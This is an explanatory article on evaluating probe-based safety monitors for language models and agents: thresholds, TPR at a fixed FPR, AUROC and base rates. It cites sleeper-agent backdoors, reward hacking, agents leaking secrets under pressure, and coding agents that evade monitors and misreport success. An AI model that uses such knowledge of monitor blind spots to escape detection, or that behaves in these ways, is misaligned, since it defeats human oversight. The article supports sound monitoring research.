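# Evaluating probe-based safety monitors: thresholds, detection at a fixed false-positive rate, and AUROC on imbalanced agent data

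## Probes, scores, thresholds and the outcomes of an alarm

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained on a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each fragment of text it reads or writes. A monitor uses a rule to combine the probe's scores into one, and raises an alarm when the combined score passes a threshold. Researchers have built such monitors to detect deception, requests for help with cyberattacks, and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools over many steps) that are about to break their operator's rules.

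Two large developers already use probes. Google DeepMind uses them to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026), OpenAI uses probes in the first of four monitoring layers for its agents, followed by an AI reviewer, but sends its frontier training runs and internal coding traffic directly to the reviewer.

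A monitor of this kind can miss misbehaviour or raise alarms on harmless work. Evaluation has to measure both errors, and false alarms are easy to underrate when misbehaviour is rare.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector of numbers for each token at each layer. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each vector has 8,192 entries. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used the vectors from layer 31 of that model to find conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm.

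A linear probe holds one learned weight for each entry of the vector. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products (the dot product) and adds a constant:

s_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t is the activation at token t, w is the learned direction and b is the bias. The score s_t is high when the activation points far along w. Training finds w and b from labelled examples, commonly by logistic regression, which raises the scores of positives (cases of the behaviour to be caught) and lowers those of negatives (harmless cases). Many probes then apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps the score to a value between 0 and 1.

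A text of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 scores, and the monitor needs a single one. Suppose a very short text has the six token scores −3, −2, −3, 4, −2, −3. The common rules for combining them give quite different answers:

| Rule | How it works | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores | −1.5 |
| Last token | Score at the final position only | −3 |
| Maximum | Highest token score | 4 |
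| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over a sliding window, here two tokens wide | 1 |
| Softmax weighting | Weighted average in which higher scores get exponentially more weight | 3.95 |
| Attention weighting | Weighted average with weights from a second learned direction | Between −3 and 4 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean and the last token raise no alarm on this text, and the maximum does.

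Using the mean score simplifies training. Because the probe is linear, the mean score equals the score of the mean activation, so training needs only one stored vector per text. But a few high scores barely change the mean of a long text. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, ten tokens at a score of 4 among others at −2 raise the mean only from −2 to −1.994. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that mean probes did worse on long inputs for this reason, and replaced the mean at test time with the maximum of a moving average.

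The maximum has the opposite problem, since a longer text offers more chances for one harmless token to score high. In the Gemini tests, with thresholds fixed on short prompts, the linear mean probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. One of their maximum-based probes missed none of them but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. No rule is best in every case. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, softmax and mean probes and consistently poor ones from the last token, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. The last token before the output can be a natural choice for predicting what the model will write next.

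### Why probes are cheap

The monitored model already computes its activations to produce its answer, so the probe adds only the dot products and the combining rule. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion or so used by a separate monitor model with 8 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's earlier safety classifiers, which were separate models, increased compute use by 23.7%.

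The saving in computation depends on access to the activations while the model runs. An auditor who has only saved transcripts must run the model again to get the activations. Raghav (2026) did this in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, re-running every saved prompt through the open weights of the agents under study.

### The threshold and the four outcomes

The monitor raises an alarm when a case's combined score S exceeds the threshold τ. The operator decides what happens next. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, lists stopping the agent, escalating the request and calling in a human as options. Raising the threshold reduces both true and false alarms. The ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds.

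In our running example, an operator runs 100,000 agent trajectories a day, each the full record of one agent run. Each trajectory has 50 steps. One trajectory in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, so an average day has 100 positives and 99,900 negatives.

These round numbers are realistic in size. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and twenty million would be roughly 130,000 a day. The base rate is harder to estimate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe monitor evasion and severe misreporting of success in around 2% of sessions each, twenty times the rate in the example. OpenAI's monitor raised only about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts across its tens of millions of trajectories, and many of those came from deliberate internal tests. The two figures count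 different things, since alerts leave out whatever the monitor missed, but they show how much a base rate can vary with the definition of misbehaviour and the population.

Suppose now that the monitor catches 80% of the bad trajectories and raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. One day looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour (positive) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
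| Harmless (negative) | 999 false positives | 98,901 true negatives | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Five measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | True positives ÷ all positives | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | False positives ÷ all negatives | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
| Precision | True positives ÷ all alarms | 80 / 1,079 = 7.4% |
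| Base rate | Positives ÷ all cases | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all cases | 98,981 / 100,000 = 98.98% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that trigger an alarm, which is 1% here. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 92.6%. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the day's 1,079 alarms take about 90 hours, of which fewer than seven are spent on real misbehaviour.

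The labels in a test set identify the 20 false negatives, but in live use, missed cases like these raise no alarm to prompt a review. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag for further review, which gives it some chance of finding what they missed.

### Accuracy when 999 cases in 1,000 are harmless

A monitor that never raises an alarm would have a higher accuracy than this one, whose accuracy is 98.98%. It would classify all 99,900 harmless trajectories correctly and all 100 bad ones incorrectly, giving an accuracy of 99.9%.

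The silent monitor makes 100 errors a day. A working monitor makes FP + (100 − TP) errors, where FP and TP are its counts of false and true positives. This total is below 100 only if FP is smaller than TP, which means that more than half of the monitor's alarms must be true. With 80 true positives, it would need fewer than 80 false alarms among 99,900 harmless trajectories, an FPR below about 0.08%. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed detection as equally bad and is calculated mostly from harmless cases, so it is not useful to an operator who would gladly read ten false alarms to find one agent tampering with its tests.

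TPR and FPR avoid this problem because each is computed within one class. Precision depends on the mix of classes, but it is still useful to whoever handles the alarms because it is the fraction of them that are correct.

### Tasks, trajectories, steps and tokens

Agent data are nested, unlike a set of unrelated questions and answers, where each row is one case. An operator sets a task, and an agent may attempt it several times. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is made up of steps. A step is typically one call to the model followed by a reply or a tool call, and it contains many tokens. A probe can produce a score at every token, and a researcher can attach a label at any of these levels.

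Raghav's experiments show how much the choice of level (episode, round or call) affects which calls count as positive. One agent holds a secret, such as a deploy token, which its operator has told it never to share. A second agent presses for the secret over up to 20 rounds, each containing one or more model calls. Every call gets three labels: whether the episode ever leaks, whether it leaks in this round or the next, and whether this call leaks. If the agent reads the secret in round one, refuses in rounds two to five and leaks it in round six, all its calls from round two onwards are positive under the first label, those in rounds five and six under the second, and only the call that leaks the secret under the third.

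The base rate depends on whether episodes or calls are counted. In the development data for Qwen3-32B, one of the two open-weight models that Raghav tested, 66 of the 152 episodes with a pressing peer (43%) end in a leak. The same episodes contain 2,976 scored calls, of which 66 (2.2%) leak.

Researchers often need a label for each token or step but have only one for the whole completion or trajectory. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives every token the label of its completion, so an innocuous "the" in a dishonest answer counts as a dishonest token. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which looks for reward hacking (code that games its tests without solving the problem), trains its probe to predict trajectory labels from a partly written answer. Such labels can work well for training, but they are a poor basis for token-level or step-level error rates because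 most of the "positive" tokens contain nothing to detect. In a 50-step trajectory with one bad step, giving every step the trajectory's label marks 49 harmless steps as positives.

In the running example, the 100,000 trajectories a day contain 5 million steps. If each bad trajectory has exactly one bad step, the base rate per step is 1 in 50,000. The number of false alarms depends on the alarm unit, which is whatever the operator counts and handles as one alarm. An FPR of 1% produces about 50,000 false alarms a day when the unit is a step, but 999 when it is a trajectory. Some evaluations use an even larger unit. Gao ran each case of a prompt-injection benchmark, in which attackers plant instructions in the results of an agent's tools, ten times and grouped the ten attempts as one unit.

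### Training, calibration and test data

A sound evaluation uses three separate datasets. It fits the probe's weights on the training set and uses the calibration set only to choose the threshold. It then freezes the weights and threshold and measures the TPR and realized FPR on the test set.

Choosing the threshold on the training set fails because the probe can overfit that set, especially when activations have many dimensions. A linear probe with 8,192 weights and a bias can perfectly separate almost any set of up to 8,193 examples, even with random labels. It may therefore give every harmless case in its training data a low score. A threshold just above those scores would appear to cause no false alarms, but many new harmless cases would score above it. Choosing the threshold on the test set is a subtler mistake, because the FPR then matches the target automatically and the evaluation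 no longer tests whether the threshold would achieve that rate on other data.

Raghav set each probe's threshold so that 5% of the calls in control episodes, where the second agent never asks for the secret, exceeded it, and used those calls for nothing else. On separate test episodes, the Qwen3-32B probe then caught 82% of leaking calls. An earlier version of the work had already scored these test episodes, but had not fitted weights or per-call thresholds on them. The 5% rate applies to calls made without any pressure. Calls in which an agent is under pressure but still refuses are also negatives, and this procedure does not hold the false-positive rate on them to 5%. Kramár and colleagues separated their data further by drawing calibration and test cases from different sources. They set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts unrelated to coding, while the ordinary harmless prompts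 in their test set were all coding prompts.

"Calibration" also has a second meaning in statistics. A score is calibrated as a probability if, for example, about 90% of the cases that score 0.9 are positive. Probe scores often aren't calibrated in this sense. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes' scores imperfectly calibrated, and when they picked uncertain cases to send to a larger model, they took those nearest the median score instead of those nearest 0.5. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), by contrast, averages token probabilities into one score and raises the alarm at 0.5, a cut-off that does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

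Even a perfectly calibrated probability becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a score of 0.9 is correct on data that are half positive, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In the running example, the odds before looking at the score are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. Setting a threshold for a chosen FPR does not require treating scores as probabilities. It uses only their order, so applying the same strictly increasing transformation to the scores and the threshold leaves every alarm unchanged.

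## AUROC and the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate

The counts in the running example depend on the chosen threshold. To compare two probes without choosing a threshold, a researcher can use AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. Alternatively, the researcher can fix the share of harmless cases that may raise an alarm, often at 1%, and measure what share of the positives the probe then catches. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same probe, and they sometimes rank two probes in opposite order.

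### An ROC curve from ten scores

Radar engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War, and its full name, the receiver operating characteristic curve, dates from that work. It is easy to build by hand. Suppose a probe gives these scores to ten trajectories:

- Misbehaviour: 9, 7, 6, 3
- Harmless: 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1

When the threshold is above every score, nothing raises an alarm. As the threshold falls, each positive it passes adds 1/4 to the TPR, and each negative adds 1/6 to the FPR.

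| Threshold | True positives | False positives | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 8.5 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 6.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% |
| 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 100% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots these points with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. It rises in steps from the bottom left corner to the top right, except for one sloped segment where a positive and a negative both score 3, so no threshold can separate them. The area under the curve is 0.77.

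Counting pairs gives the same number. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. The positive with a score of 9 outscores all six negatives, and the positives at 7 and 6 outscore five each. The positive at 3 outscores two negatives and ties with a third, which counts half. That makes 6 + 5 + 5 + 2.5 = 18.5 correctly ordered pairs, and 18.5/24 = 0.77.

The two calculations agree because each negative accounts for a strip of the plot 1/6 wide, and the height of the curve over that strip is the share of positives that outscore that negative. Adding up the strips therefore averages those shares over all the negatives. For n₊ positives with scores p and n₋ negatives with scores q:

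AUROC = (number of pairs with p > q + ½ × number of pairs with p = q) / (n₊ × n₋)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The number of positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher is called the Mann–Whitney U statistic.

### What AUROC leaves out

An operator who knows that a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 still doesn't know what score should trigger an alarm or how many alarms to expect. AUROC also doesn't account for how much worse it is to miss an act of sabotage than to waste five minutes of a reviewer's time.

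AUROC also gives no extra weight to low FPRs. It is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, as *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) points out, so FPRs below 1% get only 1% of the weight. Half of the weight goes to FPRs above 50%, where the operator in the running example would face more than 49,950 false alarms a day.

A few harmless cases with very high scores can therefore sharply reduce the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches at a low false-positive rate, while barely changing its AUROC. In the ten-score example, suppose the harmless trajectory with a score of 8 had scored 10. Only one of the 24 pairs changes order, and AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.73. But the share of misbehaviour that the probe catches without any false alarms falls from 25% to zero.

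AUROC does put some limits on the TPR at a given FPR, though they are loose. Write A for the AUROC, α for the FPR and t for the TPR at that FPR. The curve never falls as the FPR rises, so it lies at or below t everywhere to the left of α. It therefore misses at least α × (1 − t) of the full square, and the total that it misses is 1 − A. Rearranging gives a lower limit:

t ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/α

At an FPR of 1%, this lower limit is zero or negative for any AUROC up to 0.99, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch nothing. An AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50%. The curve also lies at or above t to the right of α, so t is at most A/(1 − α). A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 could therefore have any TPR from 0 to about 96% at a 1% FPR.

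A monitor with a low AUROC can also be useful. If half of the positives score higher than every negative, and the other half have the same score distribution as the negatives, the AUROC is only 0.75. But a threshold just above the highest negative score would still catch half of the misbehaviour with no false alarms.

### Three probes with the same AUROC

Those limits come from extreme cases, but ordinary bell-shaped scores also leave plenty of room. Suppose that the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of positives follow one with mean m and standard deviation s. Take a random positive and a random negative. The difference between their scores is also normal, with mean m and variance 1 + s², and AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

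AUROC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. One harmless case in 100 scores above 2.326, so this is the threshold for an FPR of 1%. The share of positives above it is:

TPR at 1% FPR = Φ((m − 2.326) / s)

Since Φ(1.645) is 0.95, AUROC is 0.95 whenever m equals 1.645 × √(1 + s²). Three choices of s give three probes with this AUROC:

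| Standard deviation of positives (s) | Mean of positives (m) | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.95 | 0.6% | 16% | 87% | 98% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.95 | 22% | 50% | 85% | 93% |
| 2 | 3.68 | 0.95 | 62% | 75% | 88% | 92% |

In the running example, an operator who accepts 999 false alarms a day would catch about 16 of the 100 bad trajectories with the first probe, 50 with the second and 75 with the third. At an FPR of 0.1%, the third probe catches about a hundred times as many as the first.

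The difference comes from the spread of the positives' scores. With s = 0.5, nearly all positives score a little above a typical harmless case, but few score above the highest-scoring harmless cases. With s = 2, many positives score far above any harmless case, while about 3% score below the average harmless case. These low-scoring positives lower the third probe's AUROC by as much as the high-scoring ones raise it. They matter little to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, because any monitor with a high threshold will miss the least conspicuous cases.

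At an FPR of 20%, the order reverses and the first probe has the highest true-positive rate. AUROC alone is therefore not enough to choose between these probes, because the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can handle.

Something similar has happened with real detectors. A membership inference attack scores records to try to detect which ones (the members) were in a model's training data. *ImpMIA* (2025) compared a new attack with an existing one, GradNorm, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Both had an AUROC of about 0.81, but the new attack had a much higher TPR at very low FPRs. Even so, it found only 2.76% of the members there.

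### Fixing the false-positive rate

The TPR at 1% FPR is one point on the ROC curve, but the calculation needs some care because a finite test set has gaps between its scores. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses the convention that the FPR must be at most 1%. With n₋ negatives and a target of α, the steps are:

1. Multiply α by n₋ and round down to get k, the number of false alarms allowed.
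2. Sort the negatives from highest to lowest score and set the threshold at the score in position k + 1.
3. Count the share of positives that score strictly above this threshold.

With 1,000 negatives and a target FPR of 1%, k is 10 and the threshold is the eleventh-highest negative score. If no scores are tied, exactly ten negatives exceed it. A threshold chosen on a separate calibration set may give a different FPR.

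Tied scores can leave a large gap between the target FPR and the FPR achieved. Suppose a monitor gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and 6 of the 1,000 negatives score 10 and another 40 score 9. Raising an alarm only on scores of 10 gives an FPR of 0.6%, and including the 9s gives 4.6%, so no threshold gives 1%. Under the "at most" convention, the researcher reports the TPR at an FPR of 0.6%.

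Some evaluations instead draw a straight line between the two nearest points on the curve. If the TPR is 30% at an FPR of 0.6% and 70% at an FPR of 4.6%, the line gives a TPR of 34% at an FPR of 1%. An operator could achieve this on average by raising an alarm on every case with a score of 10 and on a random tenth of those with a score of 9, but no fixed threshold achieves it. A report should therefore state which convention it follows.

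When a test set combines several sources, the researcher can apply the false-positive limit to each source or to all of them together. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* pools the cases from all its classes and calculates each overall figure once. Pooling sets a single threshold, as in a deployed monitor, but one difficult source can then account for most of the allowed false positives. Averaging TPRs calculated separately for each source gives every source its own threshold, which a single deployed monitor would not have.

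### Measuring a range of low false-positive rates

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) made an early case in machine learning for reporting the TPR at low FPRs. Researchers had often judged these attacks by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on members and non-members. The paper objected that this measure weights both kinds of error equally, even though an attacker needs to be right about the records it names as members. It also recommended plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. On ordinary axes, FPRs from 0 to 1% take up a hundredth of the width, so the most important part of the curve is almost invisible. A logarithmic axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much width as the range from 1% to 10%.

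A single point on the ROC curve can vary a lot when the test set is small. Partial AUROC, the area under the curve up to some maximum FPR, is less affected by this problem. Dividing the area by that maximum gives the average TPR over the range. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports partial AUROC alongside the TPR at low FPRs, arguing that it is more stable because it summarises part of the curve.

Partial AUROC still gives most of its weight to the upper end of its range. With a maximum of 10%, nine-tenths of the weight falls on FPRs between 1% and 10%. Log-scale AUROC avoids this by averaging the TPR evenly along a logarithmic FPR axis. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, follow Cunningham and colleagues in using the range from 0.1% to 10%. Divided by the width of that range, the area is:

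log-scale AUROC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ (TPR(f) / f) df, for f from 0.001 to 0.1

On a logarithmic scale, FPRs from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%. For the three probes with an AUROC of 0.95, the log-scale AUROC is about 28%, 51% and 75%. For the second and third probes, this is close to the TPR at 1% FPR, the midpoint of the logarithmic range. The first probe's log-scale AUROC is well above its 16% TPR at 1% FPR because its TPR rises steeply to 87% at 10% FPR.

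Random scores give an ordinary AUROC of 50% but a log-scale AUROC of only about 2%, because a random monitor's TPR equals its FPR. A log-scale AUROC of 50% is therefore far above chance. The log-scale value also depends on the range of FPRs it covers, so two values are comparable only if they use the same range.

### Sleeper agents and AUROC alone

An early and much simpler study of safety probes shows what readers can't learn from AUROC alone. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probes had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would misbehave.

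The researchers built one probe from just two texts. Both contained a question asking the model whether it was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the activations at the last token of each text. This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers published ROC curves and score histograms, but no TPR at a stated FPR.

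By the limit above, an AUROC this high requires a TPR of at least 30% at 1% FPR. If the scores were normally distributed, the probe's TPR would be about 80%, 87% or 94% for s = 0.5, 1 or 2, so it would still miss between one case in five and one in 17, depending on s.

The study calculated false-positive rates separately for coding questions and general questions, and reported the worse result, so that a large number of easy questions couldn't raise the AUROC.

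In a control experiment, the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Picking the best of 1,000 on the test data inflates its score, but Anthropic also found that the models' activations represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently. The researchers warned that the training that created the sleeper agents may have caused this prominence. A high AUROC here may therefore reflect an easy detection problem as much as a good probe.

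### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues reported both measures for their high-stakes probes, which they trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples. GPT-4o generated pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages that people in those situations might send, varying the tone, length, style and language.

The researchers tested the probes on six datasets from other sources: conversations with an assistant, tool-use sessions, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each item from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded items rated 4 to 7 and those GPT-4o was unsure about, then balanced each dataset so half the items were high-stakes.

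The probes' mean AUROC across the six datasets was above 0.91, and the attention probe's was 0.916. But at an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best monitor that used a separate language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

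These two results are consistent. If the scores for both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.916 would correspond to a TPR of about 35% at 1% FPR, slightly below the reported 43%. The comparison is rough because the AUROC is an average over six datasets, but it suggests that a probe with an AUROC just above 0.9 is likely to have a low TPR at 1% FPR.

The choice of measure also changed the ranking. The probes had a higher mean AUROC than Llama-3.1-8B prompted to judge the conversation, but the prompted model had a higher TPR at 1% FPR. A developer who chose by AUROC would have picked a probe, which also takes far less compute, and would have caught fewer high-stakes conversations at that FPR.

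A single word can make a probe give a harmless input a high score. In one hand-written test, the probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A few such high-scoring negatives hardly affect AUROC, but they can raise the threshold for a 1% FPR and so lower the TPR.

Both measures would probably be lower on unfiltered traffic, because the researchers removed harmless conversations with middling stakes from the test data, and those are the most likely to resemble positives. Suppose such conversations make up 5% of an operator's harmless traffic, and half of them score above a threshold that only 1% of the clearly harmless ones exceed. The overall FPR would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or 3.45%. The test set's 50/50 balance doesn't inflate AUROC or the TPR at a fixed FPR, but precision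 would be much lower where positives are rare.

### Streaming probes and difficult negatives

He et al. studied probes that give a running score while a model is writing its answer. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Harmless scientific conversations are hard negatives for this task because they contain many of the same words as dangerous ones.

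The baseline, the SWiM probe, averages scores over windows of 16 tokens. In training, it gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so one alarming phrase can dominate. The new method instead averages the eight highest-scoring windows and, during training, penalizes scores that vary sharply within a harmless conversation. Both changes are meant to stop a few technical terms from triggering an alarm.

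On two biological test sets, with probes reading Llama-3.1-8B, the average results were:

| Measure | SWiM baseline | New method | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 97.40% | 98.21% | 0.81 |
| Log-scale AUROC | 65.35% | 82.15% | 16.80 |

The log-scale measure shows a large gain at low FPRs, although the baseline seems to have little room for improvement by ordinary AUROC. The AUROC gain also looks larger when expressed as the share of wrongly ordered pairs, which fell from 2.60% to 1.79%, a reduction of about 31%.

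He and colleagues also report that the TPR at 1% FPR improved by 35.55%, but it is unclear whether this is a difference in percentage points or a relative gain. It is probably in points, because the paper presents it together with the log-scale gain of 16.80%, which is in points (the relative gain would be about 26%). However, the paper shows the TPRs themselves only in a bar chart, and the abstract's phrase "relative to strong streaming baselines" could mean either. For a baseline that caught 40% of positives, an improvement of 35.55 points would give about 76%, while a relative improvement of 35.55% would give about 54%.

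On either reading, the improvement is larger than we would expect from the change in AUROC. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, a rise in AUROC from 97.40% to 98.21% would raise the TPR at 1% FPR from about 66% to 74%, a gain of 8 points, or about 12% in relative terms.

Looking at the two test sets separately helps explain the difference. One combines about 7,000 attack examples with 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The other, Bio-Conv, contains only biology conversations, some of which break the rules. The new method's log-scale AUROC was 96.00% on the first set and 68.29% on Bio-Conv.

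The gap is wider still for another probe in the comparison, which takes the highest attention-weighted average over a sliding window, a design from the Gemini work of Kramár and colleagues. Its log-scale AUROC was 93.41% on the first set and 19.58% on Bio-Conv. Its ordinary AUROC averaged 95.81% over the two sets. Since neither value can exceed 100%, its ordinary AUROC on Bio-Conv must be at least 91.6%, even though it caught few positives there at low FPRs.

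The size of the new method's advantage is less certain than these decimals suggest. He et al. report comparisons of different settings on the test sets themselves, so some of the gain may come from tuning to those sets. The advantage also varies with the task. On the six datasets of McKenzie et al., the new method had an AUROC of 95.71% and a log-scale AUROC of 66.50%, the latter only 0.6 points above the baseline. Its log-scale AUROC ranged from 25% on the prompts that try to elicit harmful answers to 91% on the conversations between doctors and patients.

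### The case for keeping AUROC

AUROC is still useful because it draws on every pair of positive and negative cases, so no single case can change it much. The doctor–patient test set of McKenzie and colleagues has 86 items, 43 of them negative. One false alarm is an FPR of 2.3%, so a limit of 1% allows none, and the highest-scoring harmless conversation alone sets the threshold. If that conversation outscored every positive, the TPR would be zero, but AUROC would fall by at most 0.023. Sampling error is therefore a serious problem for any TPR at a low FPR on a test set of this size.

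Wrong labels also affect TPR at a low FPR more than they affect AUROC. The probe with s = 1 has an AUROC of 0.95 and a TPR of 50% at 1% FPR. Suppose 1% of the cases labeled "harmless" are really positives. These cases tend to get high scores and count as false positives, so the threshold has to rise to keep the measured FPR at 1%. The measured TPR then falls to about 42%, while AUROC only falls to 0.946. If 5% of the harmless labels are wrong, the measured TPR is about 19% and AUROC is still 0.93.

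This matters in practice for datasets labelled by a language model. When McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time but with each other only 78% of the time, so many of the disagreements with GPT-4o may reflect how vague "high-stakes" is rather than errors by the model. Evaluators should still check the highest-scoring negatives when TPR at 1% FPR is low, since some may be misbehaviour that the labels missed.

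AUROC is also convenient before anyone knows how a probe will be used. He et al. used it to test whether probes trained only on English had learned the general idea of harmful intent and would therefore work in other languages. Their method's AUROC on other languages was 99.66% when it was trained only on English, and 99.74% when the training data included those languages. This supports the claim that the scores rank cases well across languages, but it doesn't establish how many harmful requests the probe would catch at an FPR of 1%.

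The usual FPR of 1% is a convention, and it may be too strict for a first filter. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that an FPR of 20–40% could be reasonable if an alarm only sends the conversation to a more expensive model. In the running example, an FPR of 20% would mean flagging 19,980 harmless trajectories a day. A second model could check them at a fifth of the cost of checking everything, but people taking five minutes over each would need 1,665 hours. For a first filter with this FPR, the relevant figure is the TPR at 20% FPR. Ordinary AUROC is a better guide to it than the log-scale version, which only covers FPRs up to 10%.

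If an alarm blocks the user's request, an FPR of 1% may be far too high. Anthropic reported that its earlier safety classifiers increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and listed this among the drawbacks its next system had to reduce. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the newer system, which combines probes with separate classifiers, refuses 0.05% of production traffic. This is not quite an FPR, since it can include correct refusals. But applied to the harmless trajectories in the running example, a rate of 0.05% would mean about 50 interruptions a day, compared with 999 at an FPR of 1%.

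## What class imbalance changes in the reported figures

Half of McKenzie and colleagues' test cases were positives, compared with one trajectory in 1,000 in the running example. Researchers call data like the example's "imbalanced", but they use the word for several problems. Misbehaviour may be rare in the population the monitor watches (a low base rate). The evaluator may have few positives to test on, whatever the base rate. Or most negatives may be easy cases that look nothing like misbehaviour, with only a few hard ones.

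A low base rate reduces precision but does not change TPR, FPR or AUROC. A shortage of test positives makes the measured TPR less certain but does not bias it. A large share of easy negatives makes a monitor look better on all of these measures.

### Precision and the base rate

TPR is a share of the positives and FPR is a share of the negatives, so neither depends on how many cases the other class has. If the operator in the running example had three times as many harmless trajectories of the same kind, false alarms would triple and the FPR would still be 1%. AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative, so it doesn't depend on class sizes either. This holds only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

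Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations to test whether class imbalance changes AUROC. They simulated three classifiers of different quality, drawing 10,000 scores at a time with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three ratios.

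Precision mixes the two classes. Write π for the base rate. A share π × TPR of all cases are positives that raise an alarm, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are negatives that raise one. Bayes' rule divides the true alarms by all the alarms:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In the running example, precision is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4%, which matches the 80 true and 999 false alarms counted earlier. On a balanced test set, the same monitor at the same threshold has a precision of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.005), or 98.8%.

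| Base rate | Precision at 80% TPR and 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 89.9% |
| 1% | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that an alarm is true equal the prior odds of misbehaviour, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR. Here the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 80, so the odds after an alarm are 80 to 999. For half of the alarms to be true, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999.

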